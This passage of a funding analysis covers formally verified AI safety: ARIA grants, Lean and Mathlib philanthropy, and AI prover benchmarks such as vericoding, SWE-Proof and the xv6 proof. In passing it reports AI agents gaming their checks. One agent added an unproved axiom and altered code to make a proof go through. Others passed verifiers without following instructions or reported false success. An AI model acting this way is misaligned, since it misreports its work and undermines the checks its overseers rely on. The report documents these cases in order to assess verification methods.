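The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total population stays constant whatever β and γ are. This follows from the arrows alone, since each one moves people without creating or removing any. A planner could connect the infected group to a model of hospital beds. If people can travel in and out of the real city, though, the population is not constant and the model needs more arrows.

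ARIA's theory award pays for a more general version of this idea. Ammann cites an April 2026 paper in which Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, both ARIA grantees, study how to combine Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a score that never rises as the system runs, so a system that starts with a low score keeps one. Capucci and Myers use "assume-guarantee" reasoning, in which each part of a system meets a condition as long as its neighbours meet theirs. Suppose two adjoining rooms are both below 30 degrees. If engineers prove for each room separately that it will be below 30 at the next step whenever both are below 30 now, then both rooms stay below 30 forever. The engineers don't have to analyse the two rooms as one system, which helps greatly when there are thousands of parts.

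Topos is the largest of the three nonprofits for which detailed accounts or budgets are public. Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report income of $2.72 million in the year to September 2025, up from $1.83 million the year before. Governments supplied $1.77 million of the 2025 income. About $920,000, or 34% of total income, came from US federal agencies, and about $840,000 came from other governments. Most of the $840,000 was probably British, because Topos's UK subsidiary reported $582,000 in government grants and British agencies owed half of the grant payments Topos was still due. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists ARIA as the only British public funder. It also lists DARPA, NSF, the US Air Force's research office and Atlas Computing, so Atlas has been a funder as well as a grantee.

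### Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER and CORAL

ARIA has funded Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work twice. It supported a theory project, now closed, at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), and it lists a seed grant to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) as active. CORAL consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. Kosoy wrote in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that they had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The last two paid Kosoy directly.

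CORAL wants to prove that AI alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. This is difficult partly because Bayesian learning, the kind in the Scientist AI example, normally requires the true theory to be on its list of candidate theories. Two AI agents that try to predict each other may never meet this condition, because each agent's list would need a complete description of the other, including the other's description of the first.

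Kosoy and Appel's answer is "infra-Bayesianism", in which a theory can be incomplete, allowing a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case average payoff. Suppose an agent can take a certain £4 or propose a deal that pays £10 if another agent accepts and nothing otherwise. If the first agent knows only that the other accepts at least 30% of the time, the deal is worth at least £3 on average, so it takes the £4. If it learns that the rate is at least 60%, the deal is worth at least £6, so it proposes the deal without needing to know how the other agent thinks. Dalrymple and colleagues use sets of probability distributions in the same way in their definition of a world model, so the work is closer to ARIA's original aims than its name suggests.

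CORAL also studies "traps", which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Learning theory usually assumes that a learner can recover from its errors. If one of two identical switches permanently disables a power station, no learner can safely find out which by experiment, so any guarantee must rely on information that the learner has in advance.

A third subject is how learning algorithms can benefit when a problem splits into parts. A table for a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs needs about a million entries. If the function consists of ten separate parts with two inputs each, 40 entries are enough. Kosoy hopes that a theory of such reductions will explain why neural networks generalise, or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees.

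These are ambitious aims for two people. Kosoy reports that they have produced "much relevant research" over the years but names no specific result in the appeal. It sought money to hire a third researcher for about a year and raised nothing. Kosoy listed the possible failure of the chosen research direction among the risks, which is a plausible reason for caution.

### ARIA's opportunity seeds

CORAL's current ARIA grant is an opportunity seed, worth up to £500,000 and outside the main programme. In mid-2026, ARIA listed 15 seeds under "Mathematics for Safe AI", but it doesn't publish the individual amounts. If it kept to its earlier plan of at most £5 million in total, the average is no more than about £333,000. Grants of that size are comparable to some in the main programme, where the University of Oxford reported receiving £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three theory projects.

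Universities lead at least four of the seeds: two at Oxford, one at Edinburgh and one shared by Manchester and Birmingham. Companies that received seeds include the formal methods company Galois, the forecasting firm Metaculus, and Theorem. Several others went to small research groups such as CORAL and Timaeus. Some researchers have won several ARIA awards. Mirco Giacobbe, who leads the work on supermartingale certificates, is now involved in three projects.

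FV-Spec, by Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn at Galois, is a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. As in vericoding, a proof checker can mark the answers automatically. Having more tasks makes comparisons between models more precise. A measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and about one point with 10,000. But a large benchmark with badly written specifications would reward models for proving the wrong things.

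Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a coding agent that completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. Galois also has funding from RAND, a research institute, to try to verify about 1,200 lines of the encryption software WireGuard inside the Linux kernel, according to Galois' *High Voltage*. At seL4's pace, that would take about three and a half person-years. Galois and its partner, Math, Inc., hope AI can cut such jobs to days.

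Ciaran McCreesh's seed is for verifying constraint programming, in which software searches for a solution that obeys a list of rules. Checking a proposed hospital timetable is easy, but a user has no simple way to check a solver's claim that no valid timetable exists. Suppose three operations need the same operating theatre, which has two free slots. Each operation needs at least one slot, so there must be at least three bookings, but each slot can hold at most one, so there can be at most two. Together these rules require 3 ≤ 2, which is impossible. A solver can record such steps, even millions of them, as a proof certificate for a small program to check. The project aims for "end-to-end" verification, which would also cover software's translation of the hospital's problem into the solver's own format. This could be useful for the planning problems that ARIA's application teams studied,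 such as drug supply.

Jason Gross's SFBench, which brings together Theorem and the nonprofit Redwood Research, appears on the list without a description. Redwood is best known for control evaluations, which Open Philanthropy marked with a star in its 2025 call for proposals.

The seeds let ARIA support subjects outside its main plan. ARIA excluded verified software from its first applications call and closed Kosoy's theory project, but it has funded both subjects through seeds. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* also lists eleven newer grants under another director. These are for verifying physical things, for example with markers inside machine parts or signatures in DNA, and have little to do with proofs about AI.

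### Grantees with state and private money

The table covers the three nonprofits above and some of the seed recipients. Tallinn's figures for 2025 include matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors contribute.

| Recipient | Type | Government money | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing | Nonprofit | None identified | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Protocol Labs, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy |
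| Topos Institute | Nonprofit | ARIA theory award, DARPA, NSF, US Air Force | Tallinn: about $2.4 million since 2021; others |
| ALTER | Nonprofit | ARIA theory award | Tallinn: $339,900 (2023), $82,000 (2025) |
| CORAL | Nonprofit | ARIA seed | Tallinn: $140,000 (2025); Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, through Kosoy |
| Timaeus | Nonprofit | ARIA seed | Tallinn: $343,000 (2024), $276,000 (2025) |
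| Metaculus | Company | ARIA seed | Tallinn: $750,000 (2025) |
| Theorem | Company | ARIA seed, with Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy: $1 million to its founders |
| Galois | Company | ARIA seed | RAND |

Five of the eight received money from both ARIA and Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants from Tallinn to Topos, ALTER and Timaeus in the second half of 2023, before ARIA published its plan. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes all three again, so he did not withdraw after ARIA arrived. He is only one donor, and he might have given more without ARIA, but his record suggests that a large state programme does not necessarily make philanthropists leave a field. Timaeus has since merged into a larger organisation.

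Tallinn's fund and ARIA are also both willing to let a few enthusiasts decide. The fund divides its evaluators into tracks and designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the entire $213,000 for Topos came from a track with three evaluators, while the six in the main track recommended nothing for it. In 2025 the same small track supplied $211,000 of the $220,000 for Topos. If the fund had averaged all its evaluators' opinions, Topos might have received very little from it.

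### After 2027

Under Ammann's thesis, the programme's tools are open source or permissively licensed by default. Anyone will be able to use and change them after ARIA's funding ends, but someone will still have to pay engineers to fix bugs and to repair proofs that stop working when a proof assistant changes. ARIA cancelled the award for the organisation that was due to take over the code and has not named another maintainer since. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the programme's open questions.

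Topos would be a natural candidate to maintain some of the theory and modelling software, but it has little money to spare. In September 2025 it had about $1 million in cash and investments, enough for five months' spending. It was also due $2.36 million in conditional grants over the following two years, which it can count as income only as it meets the conditions. If it lost the roughly $840,000 a year it gets from governments outside the US federal system and cut nothing, it would run a deficit of nearly $600,000 a year and use up its reserves in less than two years.

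CORAL is more exposed because it has a small budget and failed to raise money for a third salary. Atlas does not depend on ARIA's money, but it no longer focuses on the ecosystem around ARIA's programme. Galois and Theorem can look for paying customers if verified software becomes cheap enough to sell. University researchers will probably keep their posts and work on whatever the next funder wants, which preserves their expertise but not necessarily ARIA's code.

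## Philanthropy for AI in mathematics

Signal Shot, CSLib and the verified zlib all depend on Lean, but much of the money behind Lean comes from donors who want better mathematics. One of them is Alex Gerko, the billionaire founder of the algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets. His firm is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which pays for AI tools for mathematicians.

### The AI for Math Fund

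XTX launched the fund with $9.2 million in December 2024, in partnership with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, which manages it. In Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Renaissance's chief executive, Tom Kalil, described the ultimate goal as a digital assistant for mathematicians, like those programmers already use.

The fund looks for projects that would help the whole field but that no single university or company has an incentive to take on, such as open-source tools and datasets for training AI. In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, Constantin (2024) also encouraged developers of formal verification tools to apply. Applicants first sent a short form, and the fund invited the most promising to write full proposals. Its advisers include the mathematician Terence Tao.

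In September 2025 the fund announced 29 grants of up to $1 million each, worth $18 million in total, or roughly $620,000 on average. The University of Cambridge, which won one of the grants, reports that XTX doubled its funding and that the fund received 280 submissions, which means about one in ten succeeded. At least 17 of the 29 project summaries mention Lean, according to *AI for Math fund projects* (Morrison, 2025).

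Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes Kevin Buzzard's project, which is building a public dataset of theorem statements from recent journals, translated into formal language. Another project will connect Lean's main library, Mathlib, to a large database of number theory. According to MIT News, a person or an AI model looking for a proof may want to consult far more facts than the finished proof uses. With the connection, only the facts that the proof needs have to be formalised.

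A few projects are closer to software. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a team, including formal methods researchers, that wants a proof assistant as versatile as a language model but logically strict. Only one title in the list of 2025 winners mentions programs. That project concerns "reactive" programs, which run continuously and respond to events, as a temperature controller does.

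In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) and XTX added $13.5 million to the AI for Math Fund, bringing it to $31.5 million. They set aside $10.5 million for a second round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other support for the field. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, second-round grants run for 12 to 24 months, and winners must make all code, data and results openly available. Decisions were due in August, but the fund's page links only to the first 29 awards. The fund also offers seed grants of up to $100,000, and in 2026 it advertised seven student summer placements with research groups.

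XTX has other projects in the same field. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced a laboratory under Buzzard that will use AI to find new results in number theory and related fields, check them in Lean and write papers that other mathematicians can follow. Other donors are becoming interested too. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI.

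### Paying for Lean

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) develops Lean itself. Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) describes a focused research organization as a nonprofit start-up that works on one problem for a few years and then disbands. The foundation had learned that universities are poorly suited to making research software faster, easier to use and sustainable. Lean FRO began in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. The original plan was for a permanent Lean Foundation to follow it (Lean FRO, 2023).

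| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Lean FRO | $1,967,868 | More reliable and accessible mathematics |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | An easier Lean that understands more natural language |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib | $5 million | A larger library, including definitions useful for programming |
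| February 2026 | Harmonic | Lean FRO | $300,000 | Formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | Proof tools for every developer, and safer AI agents |

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports Gerko's two gifts. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI system relies on Lean to check its answers, announced its gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Amazon's gift must exceed $5 million, since Lean FRO calls it the largest single donation in its history. Simons Foundation International and the investor and doctor Richard Merkin also helped to start the organisation, and XTX announced further support in September 2026, but these amounts are not public.

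Lean FRO published 12 releases in 2025 (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). That year it added "grind", a tactic that finds many routine proof steps automatically. In September 2026 it released con-leche, a separate proof checker. According to Lean's website, con-leche has been proved in Lean to be consistent, meaning it will never accept a proof of a contradiction. A second checker is useful to anyone who relies on proofs from an untrusted AI model, because a false proof then has to pass both checkers.

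Volunteers built most of Mathlib, which contains over a million lines of mathematics. They could not review new contributions fast enough, so Gerko's $5 million pays for the Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance, which hires professional reviewers.

### From Mathlib to a checked program

Funding a mathematics library can also help verify software. For example, suppose a programmer needs the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Adding them in a loop takes n steps, so the programmer would like to use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead.

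The Mathlib library defines sums and contains checked theorems about them. An AI model can learn from these theorems and use them in its own proofs. Datasets like Buzzard's add statements without proofs, which can serve as exercises.

The next step is training. Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. An exercise might be to prove that

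1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n.

The model might try induction. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. If the formula holds for n, adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the formula for n + 1. Lean accepts the proof, the model receives its reward, and training makes it more likely to try induction on similar problems. If a step is wrong, Lean rejects it and the model gets nothing. No person has to mark the work, so the model can practise on millions of exercises.

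The programmer then gives the trained model both versions of the program and asks for a proof that they always return the same number. The model shows that each pass through the loop adds the next whole number, then uses the same induction. Lean's kernel checks this proof the same way it checks one in pure mathematics.

In practice the connection is looser. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, before Gerko's gift and the AI for Math Fund. The zlib proof that de Moura described came from a general-purpose model, not a specialised prover. But in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon Web Services call generating Lean proofs "a key method" for training more accurate AI models. If they are right, funding Lean also helps general-purpose models, though nobody can trace a particular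 proof to a particular gift.

### What carries over to safety

The kernel carries over completely, because it works the same way whether a theorem concerns prime numbers or passwords. Proof-search methods carry over well, and libraries carry over in part. Amazon's SampCert, for example, proves that software protects individuals' data by adding random noise. Such a proof needs probability theory, which Mathlib covers, but also definitions of privacy that few mathematicians would have written for their own use.

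Specifications mostly don't carry over. Suppose the programmer's computer stores each number in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 4,294,967,295. For n = 65,536, the loop correctly returns 2,147,516,416. To use the formula, the computer first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537, which gives 4,295,032,832. That is too big to store, so it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². The remainder is 65,536, and halving it gives 32,768. The theorem about whole numbers is still true, but the new program is wrong. The programmer needed a theorem about 32-bit arithmetic, and nothing in the mathematics library indicated that.

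Mathematicians can also prove the wrong statement. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the two-line version false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but no correct checker will accept a proof of it.

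Buzzard discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. A mistake in such a precise list would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. Programmers often lack this safeguard, because a mistake in a software specification can make a program easier to prove correct. For example, if a programmer forgets to require that a server reject wrong passwords, a server that accepts any password will still meet the specification.

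Models of the physical world carry over least. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among the theorems that people have formalised. This theorem shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a suitable outside force. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so a correct proof about equations can describe something that never happens. An engineer who wants a guarantee for a water system still has to take measurements to find out where the equations are accurate.

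### Whether to count it as safety funding

Most of these donors do not claim to be funding AI safety, and any benefit to it is a side effect of their giving. Gerko's announcement mentions new theorems and problems in science, engineering and finance. XTX Markets gives mainly to mathematics, and has also granted £113 million to charities with a particular focus on global development and education. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues that Lean is valuable because no mathematician can personally check every result that new work depends on.

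Amazon does claim a safety aim for its gift. Cook and Bice are most excited about Lean's role in the safety of AI agents. Amazon already sells a service that limits what an agent may do, and uses Lean to prove the correctness of the language in which customers write the limits. If a customer sets a maximum refund of £100, the proof helps to ensure that the service enforces it, but if the customer types £1,000 by mistake, the service will enforce that. Cook overstates this when he says that formal verification eliminates the risk of an agent having permissions its designers never intended, because a proof covers only intentions that somebody has written down. It is still reasonable to count Amazon's gift as safety funding, in the narrow sense of controlling what agents can do, but it cannot be included in a total because no amount has been published.

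Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also on Lean's list of sponsors. This supports the best argument for counting the other gifts, which is based on what the money produces. If mathematicians' donors had not paid for a proof assistant and a library, people who want safety by proof would have to do so.

A donor's purpose affects what grantees do next. Gerko gave Lean FRO money to help mathematicians use natural language, not to model how processors store numbers. Counting gifts as safety funding because of their useful side effects would also mean including Microsoft, where de Moura created Lean, and perhaps every maker of the chips that run AI provers. The published gifts to the fund, Lean FRO and Mathlib come to about $44 million, and including them would make safety by proof look far better funded than it is. It is more accurate to list them separately, as infrastructure that safety researchers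 share with mathematicians.

### The risk of speeding up AI

Funding AI for mathematics may have harmful side effects as well as useful ones. Better provers may speed up AI in general, and some of Lean's supporters hope they will. Harmonic says it is building "mathematical superintelligence", and Cook and Bice credit Lean proofs with helping models to solve research-level problems. XTX Markets also has a financial interest in AI's progress. A headline on its news page describes the firm as having struck gold with Anthropic. People who think AI is already advancing too fast could reasonably see the AI for Math Fund as making the problem worse.

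The usual reply is that proof checking gives AI models a training signal that is harder to cheat. If a trainer tests the summing program only for values of n up to 1,000, the faulty formula passes every time, and training reinforces such code. Requiring a proof that the program is correct for every 32-bit input would prevent the formula from being rewarded. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduces a tool that turns existing sets of tests into formal verification tasks, which catch faulty programs that the tests miss.

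This advantage is a reason to expect fewer dishonest shortcuts in code and mathematics, but not slower progress. A model that learns to reason better from honest proofs may also become better at planning a cyberattack. The signal is also available only where somebody can state the goal formally, so it is little help in training a chatbot not to manipulate people.

A stronger defence is that AI companies would build provers anyway, as Google DeepMind had done before the fund existed. If so, the gifts do little to speed up AI, but they also improve safety less than they seem to. Their effect probably depends on what they pay for. Open training data is most useful to companies with enough computing power to exploit it. Independent proof checkers and careful reviews of Mathlib do less to make models more capable, and they help outsiders check what those models produce.

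## What AI provers can do and how funders responded

In November 2025 *Nature* published the method behind AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad 16 months earlier. AlphaProof was a specialised system in which a single neural network suggested tactics and estimated how promising each unfinished proof was, while a search program followed the best options and backed out of dead ends. General-purpose language models have since caught up. Leo Yao's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, describes several systems that give an ordinary model access to Lean's tools and compete with specialised provers without extra training.

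By autumn 2026 AI was proving famous conjectures. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day.

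Mathematicians had stated both conjectures years earlier, so OpenAI's models knew exactly what to prove. Programmers seldom have that advantage.

### The vericoding benchmark

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025 avoids this difficulty by supplying the specification. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, starting with the ones digit. The specification defines the value of a list, so [1, 0, 1] means 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 and [1, 1] means 1 + 2 = 3. It requires the program to return a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two inputs, which for 5 and 3 is [0, 0, 0, 1], or 8. The model has to write the program and prove that it works for lists of any length.

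The researchers left blanks for the code and the proof. After a model filled them in, a script looked for known ways of cheating, such as writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and a verifier checked the rest. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five times. The model could not edit the specification, because it might have replaced a difficult requirement with one that is always true.

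| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust (with Verus) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

People usually quote the scores in the middle column, which are higher than any single model would get. The reported rise from 68% to 96% on Dafny verification has the same problem, because the 68% was a single model's score in June 2024, while the 96% counts every program that at least one model verified. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, still a large improvement in just over a year.

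Some successful proofs also showed less than they appeared to. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in about a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the original author intended.

A specification can even reveal an unhelpful solution. In the binary task, a model can convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add them and convert the sum back to a list. Yao's thesis reproduces an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to do this on a similar task. Such a program would meet the specification but be useless to a programmer who needed the routine for numbers too long for the processor to add directly.

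### Higher scores and harder tests

Yao, supervised by Tegmark, repeated the experiment in 2026 on 423 of the better-specified Lean tasks. Under nearly the same conditions as before, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks. Yao then let the model reason before answering, use its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematics library. With ten calls to the model per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%, at about 15 cents a task, assuming favourable pricing. With 50 calls it solved 95.0%. The 2025 scores had probably understated what models could already do, because the test so limited how they could work on each task.

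*AlgoVeri* (2026), a harder benchmark, sets the same classical algorithms as tasks in all three languages. In February, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean, even with 15 rounds of repair. The models handled sorting and basic data structures reasonably well but struggled with graph algorithms. Some also produced programs that passed the verifier without following the instructions.

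Verifying real software also requires making many proofs fit together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the outlines of 43 multi-part Lean projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

An average project has about 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87% chance of success, the agent would complete only about one project in 6,000. It completed well over half of the projects, so the failures must have clustered in a few difficult ones. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few missing invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a program's run. Trying to prove each specification separately doesn't help much if the agent never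 discovers the invariants they share.

### Whole systems verified with AI

People who work with the agents for weeks can get much further than a 90-minute test suggests. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of code. Their theorem covers the machine code as it runs on eight processor cores, including what happens when the power fails. It implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer will reply.

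The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the operating system. Nobody has to read it because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* puts the cost at under $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus some computer rental. The surviving records show 6,058 prompts and 2,153 hours of work by the agents.

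If both researchers worked on xv6 for all 102 days, they verified about 11,900 lines per person per year, about 35 times seL4's rate. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different things. For instance, the xv6 theorem does not rule out one process leaking data to another.

In November, *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) reported the verification of a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages. To gain speed, such engines translate a page's code into machine code while it runs, and guess what type of data each operation will receive. A missing check on one of these guesses can let an attacker corrupt the browser's memory. AI agents under Ebner's direction wrote 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. The theorem guarantees that the finished program never crashes, whatever code an attacker gives it. It does not guarantee correct results, so an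 engine that printed 5 for 2 + 2 could still satisfy it.

In February, de Moura wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents could build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000 but could not yet prove it correct. By August, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* had described a much smaller verified compiler and a processor design, which one researcher and a group of AI agents had produced in five weeks. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

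These projects still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents very good at completing proofs but poor at inventing abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents reasoned directly about the contents of disk blocks and got lost in the detail until the researchers had them reason about files and directories instead. Another time, an agent failed to notice a bug in xv6, changed the code and added an unproved axiom to make the proof work. The project's automatic checks list every axiom the main theorem uses, which is a good defence against unproved additions like this.

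Lean FRO gives a similar account of Ilya Sergey's work on part of Move, a language for smart contracts. He completed 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, which would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies.

### Writing the specification

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of what remains difficult. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, together with the correct fixes, and built a formal specification for each. They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different amounts of help.

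Without help, the model's fixes passed the projects' hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. AI auditors also searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the correct one, and only 58.2% passed that check. The test pass rate barely changed when the model was asked to write its own specification and prove its code against it. Giving it a correct specification raised the rate to 95.1%, averaged over three verifiers. Part of that gain came because the specification revealed which functions to change. A model given only this information reached 88.2%, so about seven of the ten points came from the rest of the specification.

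One of the bug reports concerned a chart whose automatic limits cut off some of the data. The specification requires every point to lie inside the chart's limits and each limit to touch at least one point. For points at (0, 0) and (4, 3), the horizontal axis must run from 0 to 4 and the vertical axis from 0 to 3. If the specification omitted the second requirement, axes running from −1,000 to 1,000 would also pass, and the data would shrink to a dot.

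The model rarely made that kind of mistake, but only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that they covered too little of the task. For example, if a fix must change how a program both draws a chart and saves it, a specification that mentions only drawing puts no limits on what the program saves. The auditors were also AI models, so these figures are less certain than a proof would be.

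AI had also written the benchmark's correct specifications, but it could see the correct fix and the hidden tests, and Ma and colleagues rejected any specification that failed a long series of checks. This suggests that the main obstacle for the model is now working out everything people want from a vague request, rather than writing in the formal language.

Agents can't be relied on to find their own mistakes. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs to check the answers of other software. In one case, the agent's own validation reported full success although its definitions allowed a false proof. In another, a verified checker could still print the wrong verdict. Reviews and tests that the agents did not control caught both errors. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI can produce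 the proofs.

### Modelling the world

None of these benchmarks tests whether an AI model can describe a physical system, so there is much less evidence about world models. The closest measurement is in SWE-Proof, where the model had to state assumptions about existing functions that its code would call. At most 5% of the model's specifications failed the audit because of a false assumption. That is encouraging, but anyone can test an assumption about a function by running it thousands of times, while a grid operator can't repeat a heatwave to test a model of the grid.

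The xv6 project shows how much work it takes to model even a computer. An industry body maintains an official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in it. They also had to write their own models of the shared memory, the disk and power failures. To test their model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then proved that the model allowed every outcome they had observed. Such tests can expose errors, but the model could still be wrong about programs nobody ran. A hospital would be harder to model because there is no official model to start from, and patients and staff are far less predictable than a processor.

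### Advances and funding decisions

| Date | Advance | Funding decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof reaches silver-medal standard | |
| December 2024 | | XTX launches the AI for Math Fund |
| February 2025 | | Open Philanthropy leaves formal verification out of its $40 million call |
| September 2025 | Best single model solves 18% of vericoding tasks in Lean | AI for Math Fund announces 29 grants |
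| November 2025 | *Nature* publishes AlphaProof's method | ARIA explains why it cancelled the £18 million award |
| April 2026 | | Beneficial AI Foundation launches Signal Shot |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 solves 95% of 423 Lean tasks | ARIA opens its £20 million cybersecurity call |
| September 2026 | Researchers publish the xv6 proof | |
| October 2026 | OpenAI proves the Unique Games and local smoothing conjectures | |

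ARIA cited the general trend in AI capability, not prover scores, when it explained the cancellation. Ammann did the same in the new thesis, which lists the AlphaProof paper only as further reading. Only the cybersecurity call cited vericoding results, so prover progress seems to have influenced ARIA's later funding more than its decision to cancel.

The general trend was a better guide than the prover scores. In November 2025, a funder who looked only at the 18% for Lean could easily have concluded that somebody needed to fund a specialised laboratory. Six months later, an ordinary commercial model was solving nearly all of the better-specified tasks, and the xv6 researchers needed only Claude subscriptions. ARIA was right that it didn't have to pay for proof search, but it is less clear that it was right about the rest of the laboratory's work, which included helping experts write world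 models. ARIA's tooling strand does fund interfaces that help people review specifications and assumptions, which is where the 2026 evidence suggests money is most needed.

Tegmark, who runs the Beneficial AI Foundation, cited prover progress most directly. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he used the rise from 68% to 96% and the three vericoding scores to argue that AI could soon turn its knowledge into verified software. He correctly predicted that the scores would soon get much better, but did not mention that the figures combined several models. His foundation also had a stake in the benchmark, since eight of its thirteen authors worked there and Tegmark was another author. The scores are weak evidence of whether AI can extract knowledge from a neural network, because every task came with a prewritten specification.

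The mathematics donors mostly treated better provers as something to pay for.

No such reason is on record for other decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives purposes such as "general support" for Tallinn's and Moskovitz's grants, so it is unclear whether prover progress influenced the $2.8 million for Atlas Computing in 2026. Open Philanthropy's unexplained omission of formal verification came seven months before the vericoding benchmark, when there was much less evidence that AI could verify software, so doubts about provers would have been reasonable. When Berger and Oehlsen praised Theorem later that year, they argued from AI progress in general. If weak provers were the reason for the omission, the grantmaker would likely spend more on the field as provers improved. Its $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 is consistent with this, but the timing alone can't establish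 the motive.

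## Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution

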